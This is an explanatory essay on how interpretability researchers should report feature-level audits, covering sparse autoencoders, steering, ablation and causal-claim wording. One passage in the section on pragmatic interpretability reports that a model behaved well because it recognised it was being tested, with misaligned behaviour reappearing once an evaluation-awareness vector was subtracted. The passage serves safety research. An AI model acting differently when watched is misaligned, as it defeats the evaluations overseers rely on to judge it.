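# Reporting standards for claims about features inside AI models: controls, thresholds and protocol versions

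## What a feature-level audit measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers break the network's internal activity into features, name them (for example, "Golden Gate Bridge" or "code error"), and often claim that a feature controls a behaviour, meaning that the model shows more or less of the behaviour when the feature is turned up or down. A feature-level audit is the set of measurements behind such a claim. It measures when the feature is active, how well the name fits those occasions, and how the output changes when a researcher adjusts the feature directly.

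### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token it computes an activation, a long list of numbers, and revises that list layer by layer. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total instead of overwriting it. In simplified notation, layer $\ell$ computes

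$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the attention module, which moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's activation separately. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. All later layers read from it, so a change that a researcher makes halfway through the model can affect everything computed afterwards. Much feature work takes place there for that reason.

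Neurons, the individual numbers in an MLP's internal list, are hard to read even though they are the obvious thing to inspect. Many are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are also hard to read, because no operation there singles them out and a meaningful direction can point anywhere.

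For an audit, a feature is a direction in activation space, usually one that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition, so anyone who uses the word in their sense has already asserted part of what an audit should test. Defining a feature only as a direction leaves causal relevance for the audit to test.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations recorded from the model under study. It has two halves:

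$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ by adding up columns of $W_{dec}$, each weighted by its entry in $z$. Those columns are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimises

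$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total size of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Designers usually fix the decoder columns at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match, without making the activations any sparser.

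The function $\sigma$ determines which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the negative ones to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the designer fixes the number of active features directly and can drop the penalty term. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to language models.

For example, suppose $h = (5, 4)$, the biases are zero, and the dictionary holds three unit vectors, $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. The encoder's raw scores for them are 2, 5 and −1. ReLU keeps the first two scores, and the decoder returns $2(1,0) + 5(0.6,0.8) = (5,4)$, a perfect reconstruction. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns $(3,4)$, with a squared error of 4. The loss above is $7\lambda$ for the two-feature code and $4 + 5\lambda$ for the one-feature code, so the less accurate code has the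 lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Whether feature 1 is "active" on this token therefore depends on a training choice as well as on the model.

Real dictionaries are far larger and leave more out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature accounted for. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead: they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The team also took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and looked for matching neurons in the preceding layers. For 82% of these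 features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, which suggests that the SAE was not just rediscovering neurons. A second training run can yield a substantially different dictionary, so a feature number identifies a feature only within the exact SAE it belongs to.

### One feature from label to output

Feature 31164353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary is the best-known case. Templeton and colleagues ran text through the model, ranked passages by how strongly each activated the feature, and displayed examples from the top 20. Almost all of the examples were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they labeled the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

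Nobody can label millions of features by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that uses other language models to write the labels. They collected activations over ten million tokens of web text, showed an "explainer" model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each with the activating words marked, and asked it for a short description. When the snippets came only from the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responds to at lower strengths. Drawing snippets from the whole range of activations sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful.

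The next step is to score the label, which can be done in several ways. In simulation scoring, the older method, a model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, the model judges only whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens are marked and the model judges whether the marking is right. Paulo and colleagues checked these scores against human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, with two methods that use less compute near 0.33. A claim that a label scored well is therefore incomplete without the scoring method and the texts used. For the bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade roughly 1,000 activations against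 a written rubric. Strong activations matched the label closely, while weak ones extended to other San Francisco landmarks.

That procedure tests whether the concept is present when the feature fires. It does not test whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledged they had found harder to measure rigorously. It also does not test the feature's effect on the model's output, so a feature whose label fits the texts perfectly may still lack the causal effect the label suggests.

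For that the auditor has to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h' = h + c\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = w / \lVert w\rVert$$

Here $w$ is the feature's decoder column and the coefficient $c$ sets the strength. Return to the toy activation $h = (5,4)$ and steer feature 2, whose direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with $c = 5$:

$$h' = (5,4) + 5\,(0.6,0.8) = (8,8)$$

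The activation's length goes from about 6.4 to 11.3, so this is a heavy push. The same push would be light if $h$ were a hundred times longer. Activation lengths also vary widely across real models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average residual-stream lengths of about 1,577 in the Qwen model they studied, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. A coefficient of 10 is more than a quarter of the typical activation in Llama and well under 1% in Qwen. They also state that they apply the push to every token, including the prompt and the formatting tokens around it. Another team could reasonably use the same formula but steer only the generated text, which would be a different experiment.

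Many papers use a variant called clamping. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defines feature steering this way, as fixing the feature's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$, and the bridge experiment did the same. If the auditor leaves the unreconstructed remainder in place, clamping amounts to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,w$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's activation before the intervention. In the toy case feature 2 starts at 5, so clamping it to 10 adds 5 units and lands on $(8,8)$ again, exactly like steering with $c=5$. On a token where the feature starts at zero, the same clamp adds 10 units and the same steering still adds 5. The handling of the remainder can matter too. With the TopK code from earlier, an auditor who passes on only the edited reconstruction gets $(6,8)$ instead of $(8,8)$.

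When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They took this and similar results as compelling evidence that their labels matched how the model uses its features, although this striking result came from an activation strength the model never reached in the recorded data.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution, which is the same as clamping it with $\alpha = 0$. In the toy case, this means subtracting $5(0.6,0.8)$, which leaves $(2,0)$. "Ablation" could also mean removing everything along the feature's direction, including what other features contribute. The activation has a component of 6.2 along $(0.6,0.8)$, and removing all of it leaves $(1.28, -0.96)$. If a report states only that the feature was "ablated", readers can't tell which procedure was used.

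The last step is to measure the effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this in a synthetic setting where the true features are known. It feeds in inputs with one feature present, zeroes the matching SAE entry, and divides the drop in that feature's reconstructed output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the ablation damaged everything about equally. With a language model, the auditor has to define the behaviour first. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied the tendency of small chat models to fall into a narrow vocabulary when asked introspective questions. For Qwen, they chose eight nouns naming mental or philosophical categories and counted the completions that contained any of them. The rate was 81.7% on introspective prompts and 0.3% on prompts about recipes and car repair. Steering against each model's top-ranked feature cut its rate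 to between 9% and 40% of the starting value. These percentages depend on the word list. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen excluded two more nouns that passed the automatic cut-offs because they considered them too generic, and they report that including them would have raised the 81.7% to 88.8%.

Paulo and colleagues offer a measure that needs no word list. Their intervention score is the increase in the probability that a scoring model assigns to a label when given text generated under the intervention instead of ordinary text. Since a strong enough intervention makes any output easy to describe, they compare scores only between interventions of equal strength, defined by how much each changes the model's next-token probabilities.

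### Auditing a model and auditing a claim

"Audit" covers two activities. The first is examining a model, using its features as evidence. For example, a developer might compare a model before and after fine-tuning, find a feature that has become more active, and ask whether it explains some new misbehaviour. The second is testing an interpretability claim, such as a published claim that feature 26221 encodes the AI self-disclaimer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* and the steering-grid paper are both audits of the second kind.

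A model audit takes claims about features as premises, so it should disclose much the same information as an audit of those claims, even though the two can lead to very different decisions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. That finding does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature or that the original had no way of representing the same thing. A feature's failure to activate can be just as misleading. When Paulo and colleagues ran their web-text sample through a large public dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, in passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. If a safety audit reports only that a "deception" feature did not activate, the result so far may reflect the test texts as much as the model.

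### Complete reporting and good method

A study can disclose everything and still be unsound. A team could steer one feature at one strength on three prompts, without a comparison, and publish all its code and outputs, yet show very little. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen release a script that recomputes every number in their paper and stops at any mismatch. This is excellent reporting, and it guarantees that the numbers follow from the data. It does not establish that the prompts, word list and comparisons were the right ones, but the release lets other people debate those choices.

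The converse case is more common and harder to deal with. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often present selected examples, may leave out failures, and do not compare their methods adequately with simple baselines such as random activations. Readers can't tell whether a missing comparison was never run, which is a weakness of method, or was run and left out, which is a failure of reporting, so they can't give the paper credit for it either way.

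The Claude 3 Sonnet paper is mixed in this respect. Templeton and colleagues state that they chose their four introductory features because they were straightforward to interpret, and that these features do not represent the dictionary as a whole, so readers know how far to generalise. They also withheld the model's size and left the units off certain plots, citing safety and commercial reasons. After publication, one critic said that the paper relied on hand-picked demonstrations without competitive baselines and that Anthropic's publicity oversold it. Others replied that the team had been open about how much remained unsolved.

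Small omissions can matter as much as these. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the procedure for matching SAE directions to true features ignores sign, because a direction and its opposite correlate equally strongly with the feature. The first version of the steering code assumed every match was positive, so it steered negatively matched features in the wrong direction. The corrected code requires the sign as an input. Readers could not tell from the description "we steered the matched feature" which version was used.

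## What it means to say that a feature controls a behaviour

Researchers who steer a feature and find that the model refuses more requests often write that the feature "controls" refusal. Readers can interpret that claim in at least five ways.

| Claim | What it asserts about a "refusal" feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature tends to be active when the model refuses | Recorded activations on refused and accepted requests |
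| Effect | Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses | Steering or ablation, compared with unaltered runs on the same prompts |
| Specificity | Changing this feature moves refusal more than a comparable change elsewhere does | The same intervention on matched controls |
| Reliance | The unaltered model uses the feature when it refuses | Ablation during ordinary refusals, again with matched controls |
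| Uniqueness | The feature is the mechanism of refusal, and nothing else does the same work | A stated class of alternative mechanisms, with evidence against each |

The claims are partly independent. A feature that never fires during ordinary refusals may still produce refusals when someone steers the model strongly along its direction, so it can affect refusal without correlating with it. The model's refusals may also depend on a feature that is already fully active on every harmful request, so steering it further adds little.

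### Effect and specificity as quantities

Let $Y$ be a score for one output, for instance 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The effect of steering along the unit direction $\hat w$ with coefficient $c$ is

$$\Delta(\hat w, c) = E[Y \mid do(h + c\hat w)] - E[Y]$$

where $E$ is the average over a stated set of prompts. The $do$ marks an activation that the experimenter has set, as opposed to one that the experimenter has only observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the difference with a barometer. Air pressure affects both the reading and the chance of a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the dial by hand leaves the weather as it was. A feature can be like the dial, if some earlier computation causes both its activity and the refusal.

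Specificity subtracts the average effect of $K$ matched controls, which are directions $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_K$ chosen to equal $\hat w$ in stated respects:

$$S(\hat w, c) = \Delta(\hat w, c) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta(\hat u_k, c)$$

Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests without steering, 60% when steered along $\hat w$, and 20% on average when steered along the controls. The effect is 55 percentage points (60 minus 5), and the specificity is 40 points (60 minus 20, because the unsteered rate cancels out). Readers therefore can't calculate specificity from a report that gives only the rates before and after steering along $\hat w$, because they also need the average rate for the controls.

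Both quantities depend on the definition of $Y$. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", tested on the prompt "My favorite sport is". The unaltered model answered baseball. With the feature clamped at a coefficient of 1, it answered soccer and then mentioned basketball, but not tennis. At 2, it wrote about tennis before returning to other sports. At the lower setting, the feature therefore has an effect if $Y$ is "names a sport other than baseball", but not if $Y$ is "mentions tennis".

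The formula for specificity compares directions, so it doesn't measure off-target effects. A direction could affect refusal more than every control does and still damage the model's other abilities. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested an automatic feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire on two Llama models, using 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On the larger model, steering scored 3.57 for producing the requested behaviour, against 3.10 for asking in the prompt, but accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. On the smaller model, accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. These figures come from one tool, one benchmark and one model family, but they show that steering can produce the target behaviour and still make the model much less accurate on other tasks.

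An average can also hide reversals. If steering raises the refusal rate by 40 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 30 points on the rest, the mean effect is still an increase of 19 points. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes opposite effects in earlier work by Tan and colleagues, where some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector pushed the output the wrong way. Anyone who claims a reliable effect should therefore report the spread across prompts along with the mean.

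### Reliance and uniqueness

Steering shows how a model responds to an activation that the experimenter supplies, whereas reliance concerns the activations the model produces itself. For a feature said to control refusal, the natural test of reliance is to take prompts that the model refuses without intervention, ablate the feature, and count how many it still refuses. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its recorded range, which establishes an effect at that strength but leaves open whether the model relies on the feature at its normal strength.

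*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways that steering with a vector can change a behaviour even if the model does not normally rely on that vector to produce it. The vector may blend several concepts, it may be one of many that would work equally well, or it may exploit a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation never takes. The paper adds that a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, because another pathway could produce the same behaviour. It recommends testing for both, as Heimersheim and Nanda had proposed, by restoring the component's activity in a run where the behaviour is missing to see whether the behaviour returns, and by corrupting that activity in a normal run to see whether the behaviour disappears.

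A null result from ablation is much weaker evidence than a positive one. If ablating the feature stops the refusals and ablating matched controls does not, the model probably relied on the feature on those prompts. If refusals continue, the model may not have been using the feature, or a backup pathway may have compensated for its loss.

No experiment on a single feature can show that it is the only mechanism behind a behaviour. That claim requires a stated class of alternatives, since nobody can rule out every other mechanism without saying what counts as one. The word "mechanism" makes the claim stronger still. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes its sense of the term from the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions and their organisation. *Mechanistic?* (2024) records a narrower usage, which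 requires the complete causal pathway from input to output. A single direction in one layer is at most part of a mechanism in either sense.

### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues classify such claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides causal questions into three levels, or rungs. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises them as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom indicates about a disease, doing covers whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers whether a headache that stopped after aspirin would have stopped without it. Evidence from a lower rung usually does not settle questions on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not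 settle questions about interventions (doing) or counterfactuals (imagining).

Joshi and colleagues apply the rungs to refusal. On the first rung, association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused and tests whether the activations $h$ predict the label $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there.

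On the second rung, intervention, the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate. If the two differ, the researcher can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The difference does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

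The third rung, counterfactual, concerns a single case. For example, after a model complies with a particular harmful prompt, a researcher might ask which change in its activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further argument.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in practice. Pearl's method for evaluating such claims has three steps: infer the hidden circumstances behind the observed case (abduction), make the change (action), and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed (prediction). In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is whether it would have answered "Rome" if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching, which copies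 an activation from one run into another, performs the second step but lacks the structural model that the other two require.

That seems too pessimistic for an ordinary neural network, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it, whereas nobody can go back and withhold a patient's aspirin. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a deterministic causal model in which the input is the only outside influence, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. An auditor who has the prompt, and the random seed if the model samples its words, has no hidden circumstances left to infer. The auditor can then answer the Eiffel Tower question with one more run. Joshi and colleagues partly concede this, since their open research questions include when activation patching coincides with a true counterfactual in transformers.

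The rerun is hard to interpret because, as Joshi and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper, the observed change may depend on where the replacement activation came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. The rerun shows that this substitution changed this output. Describing the substitution as "removing the concept of refusal" is an additional claim about what the direction means.

On this reading, correlation belongs on the first rung of the ladder, and effect and specificity belong on the second. Whether the model relied on the feature for a given prompt is a third-rung question in form, although much of the evidence comes from ablating the feature and rerunning the model. Uniqueness does not fit the ladder well. Joshi and colleagues explain in an appendix that going from "a mechanism" to "the mechanism" requires evidence against the alternatives, so a claim without that evidence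 is not a mismatch between rungs.

### A pilot study of claim wording

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often published wording goes beyond what the method supports. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its language. "Correlates with" and "is decodable from" count as rung 1, "causally affects" and "mediates" as rung 2, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "controls" as rung 3. A claim has a gap if its language ranks higher than its method.

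Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. In 76 of them the gap was one rung, typically because a paper described an activation-patching result by saying that a component "performs" or "encodes" something. In the other 23 the gap was two rungs, for example when a paper went from a successful probe to the claim that the model "encodes" a concept.

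Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs in an interactive session with human oversight. The team defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, which found that 84% of them needed no correction. When the same model classified the claims again in an automated run with one fixed prompt, the share with a gap fell to 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues expected some difference because the first round had involved tools and repeated refinement.

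Six other models also classified the claims in the automated run. Their rates ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for the method's rung. It was 0.56 for the wording's rung, below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance, and all seven models chose the same wording rung for only about a third of the claims. The 31-point gap between the lowest and highest rates is wider than the 19-point confidence interval around the headline figure. That interval accounts for the sampling of papers but not for the larger uncertainty about how to classify verbs.

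Hedges didn't affect a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". The pilot therefore measures what a hurried reader might take from a sentence, which can be stronger than what its writer meant. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. In a more lenient count, they excused 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or a phrase such as "the circuit", and the rate dropped to 47.0%. The pilot supports the conclusion that wording stronger than the method is common, but it doesn't establish a precise percentage.

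### The dispute over the word "controls"

The pilot's codebook lists "steering → controls" as a recurring pattern of overstatement, because steering is a rung 2 method and "controls" is a rung 3 verb. But a case study in the same paper concludes that rung 2 evidence is enough to say a direction "affords behavioural control" if refusal shifts with the scale at which the direction is added. Saying that the model represents the concept requires more evidence.

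Other verbs have the same problem. The codebook puts "encodes" at rung 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for practitioners lists "X encodes Y" as an association claim. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" therefore has a two-rung gap under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. The codebook also counts interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two inputs, as interventional evidence, while the checklist counts them as counterfactual. The annotators' disagreement is less surprising given these inconsistencies in the source of their instructions.

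A long tradition in philosophy supports the case study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulability theories treat causes as means of changing their effects. In interventionism, James Woodward's modern form of the idea, $X$ causes $Y$ if a suitable intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. Interventionists count reliable manipulation as causal control, so a successful steering experiment could justify the word "control" without any theory of what the model represents.

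A "suitable" intervention must meet strict conditions, however, and steering can fail each of them. In Woodward's account, the intervention alone must set the value of $X$, so that the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it. Clamping does this for the feature's activation, but steering only adds to that activation.

The intervention must also affect $Y$ only through $X$. The encyclopedia's example is a drug trial in which giving patients a pill makes them feel better even though the drug does nothing. A push that garbles the text could similarly raise a refusal score if the scoring rule counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal.

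A third condition excludes interventions that share a cause with $Y$. Some methods, such as one that *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes, adjust the steering strength to each input. With these methods, comparing strongly and weakly steered prompts would confuse the effect of steering with differences between the prompts.

Finally, the other causes of $Y$ must stay the same, except those on the path through $X$. Overlapping features make this difficult. In the toy example from the previous section, steering by 5 along $(0.6, 0.8)$ moved the activation from $(5,4)$ to $(8,8)$. This raised the components along both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so later layers that read either direction also received a changed input.

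Under interventionism, researchers can therefore say "controls" on rung 2 evidence, provided they can show that the intervention was clean. Matched controls are a practical but partial way to show this. A side effect that any push of the same size would cause also appears in the controls, so subtracting their effect removes it. Woodward's view can also account for reliability. As the encyclopedia reads it, a claim about what an intervention would do should hold for every such intervention within the stated background conditions. An effect that reverses on a third of the prompts fails that test unless the claim excludes those prompts.

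Pragmatic interpretability requires even less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. The paper's leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

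That was useful whether or not the vector was the only mechanism behind evaluation awareness. But even in this example, the effect must be specific to the vector. If equally strong steering in arbitrary directions also raised the rate to 8%, the figure would reflect damage from steering rather than previously hidden behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team had already given much the same warning, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark of admissions but miss strategic deception. Both papers also use failures to generalise as evidence. The DeepMind team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data, and they mostly did not.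 Joshi and colleagues take such failures to show that the training data was never enough to identify the right features, while the DeepMind team takes them to show the value of testing, since it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful from six months of work on reconstruction metrics. These conclusions are compatible, but there is still a dispute over whether researchers must state in advance the conditions under which a result should carry over, or may discover them by trying.

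A control claim, meaning that changing a feature reliably and specifically changes a named behaviour, falls between these positions. It requires interventions, matched controls and results across a stated range of prompts. It does not require evidence that the model relies on the feature or that no other feature controls the behaviour. If a paper uses only the word "controls", readers have to guess which of these meanings is intended, and one more sentence would make it clear.

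### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, approach the same gap from econometrics. Economists who claim that a policy caused an outcome state the assumptions that allow their data to support the claim, for instance that treating one person does not affect another's outcome. Lin and Liu compress their case into the slogan "validation is not identification". The argument has four premises:

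1. Data support a causal claim only under certain conditions, its identification assumptions.
2. Validation metrics, such as the change in behaviour under steering or the effect of an ablation, measure what happened. They do not test those conditions.
3. A proposed mechanism can therefore score well and still be the wrong cause.
4. Interpretability papers make causal claims and offer such metrics in place of the assumptions.

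They conclude that any paper using causal language should disclose its assumptions, and they propose a five-part protocol for doing so.

The first premise is standard in causal inference. The third has good support. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues, who found that researchers can patch a direction inside a model, get the behaviour they predicted, and still be wrong about which direction the behaviour depends on.

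The second premise is too broad for steering. Economists need elaborate assumptions largely because they often cannot set the treatment themselves. An interpretability researcher sets the activation directly, so the effect $\Delta$ of adding that vector on those prompts follows from the experiment with very few assumptions. Lin and Liu accept part of this when they write that steering shows a feature to be causally relevant. What steering leaves open is the step from "this vector has an effect" to "this feature is a real unit of the model's computation". For SAE features, they list four assumptions behind that step:

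- Dictionary basis recoverability: the SAE has found the model's true feature directions, and not one arbitrary set among many.
- Feature atomicity: the features do not break down into simpler ones.
- Monosemanticity: each feature corresponds to one coherent concept.
- Feature completeness: the dictionary contains every feature that matters causally.

Some of these assumptions are already in doubt. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. In further experiments, features broke down into combinations of others, which counts against atomicity. Completeness is doubtful for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

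The five claims need these assumptions to different degrees. Effect and specificity need none of them, because they concern a vector, and a vector from a flawed dictionary can still have a large and specific effect. Calling the vector "the refusal feature" assumes monosemanticity. Reliance depends partly on atomicity, because if the feature combines two simpler ones, the model may rely on only one of them. Uniqueness depends most on completeness, because a mechanism missing from the dictionary is an alternative that nobody has examined. A disclosure rule should not demand all four assumptions for every steering result, but it should require papers to disclose any move from effect to uniqueness.

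The fourth premise is empirical, and Lin and Liu support it with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers, chosen deliberately from several branches of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five, including Templeton and colleagues' paper, used a validation metric as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so partially. The two that kept validation and identification separate were both studies of how validation methods fail.

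For the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects their raw agreement for chance.

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Presence of a falsifiability test | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
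| Metric used in place of assumptions | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a metric in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. When another coder reassessed the papers, agreement with the earlier verdicts on disclosure was barely above chance, at a kappa of 0.08. Lin and Liu treat this as further support for their case, arguing that a paper has not stated its assumptions clearly if readers can't agree on whether it states them. They may be right, but an unclear coding scheme or too little material to judge from would also produce low agreement.

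The coders saw only each paper's title, branch of research, venue, year and abstract. Lin and Liu disclose this, yet they present it as their robust structural finding that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section. An abstract cannot contain a section of the main text, so the count would have been zero even if every paper had included one. One author also recoded 20 of the papers and again found no such section, but that check relied on abstracts too.

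Only the first audit covers the full text of papers. It found no dedicated sections in a sample of ten. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, up to a quarter of all papers could still have such a section. Lin and Liu reply that their position rests on the logic of causal claims and does not depend on prevalence. That defence holds for the first three premises. For the fourth, the evidence about main texts is one coder's reading of ten papers, six of which discussed their assumptions at least in part.

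## Why a fitting label does not establish a causal effect

GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, can usually complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 such prompts, and it got 239 right and 61 wrong. They compared how strongly 24,576 SAE features fired on the two groups, looking for features that might explain the failures.

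Feature 17491 had a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, which gives a Cohen's d of 2.93. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, gives the feature a label about cryptographic keys, and the label scored 96 out of 100. Each prompt mentions one of eight objects, including "the keys". GPT-2 Small failed 42 of the 45 prompts that mention keys and only 19 of the other 255.

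Ablating the cryptography feature reduced the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts from three to two. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had started with the obvious explanation that the word "keys" activates a cryptography concept, which then disrupts the model's handling of the names. If that were true, the ablation should have repaired many of the 42 failures.

The feature seems simply to mark the word "keys", whether the model passes or fails the prompt. It was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, and the model failed 42 of the prompts containing "keys" and passed 3.

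Two more checks weakened the original explanation. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 best features, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but added no predictive power. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also drew the prompts with five random seeds, including the original. The model failed at least 75% of the keys prompts in every run, but feature 17491 had the largest d in only one. All five runs used the same SAE, and the ten highest-ranked features in the original run had d values between 2.66 and 2.93, so small changes in the prompts could reorder them. The change in ranking is a reason to distrust the choice of a single top feature, but it doesn't mean that feature 17491 stopped tracking the word.

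The ablation rules out only the simplest causal explanation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that several features could share the causal role, or the damage could occur before layer 8, where they intervened. They also had no positive control, such as an edit at that layer known to repair the keys prompts, so readers can't tell whether any single-feature ablation there could have worked.

### Causal inertness in a toy model

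The toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions, dropping the ten least important and representing the other 22. The audit compares two TopK SAEs, each with 128 dictionary entries. The well-trained SAE keeps four entries active per input, and the degraded one keeps 13.

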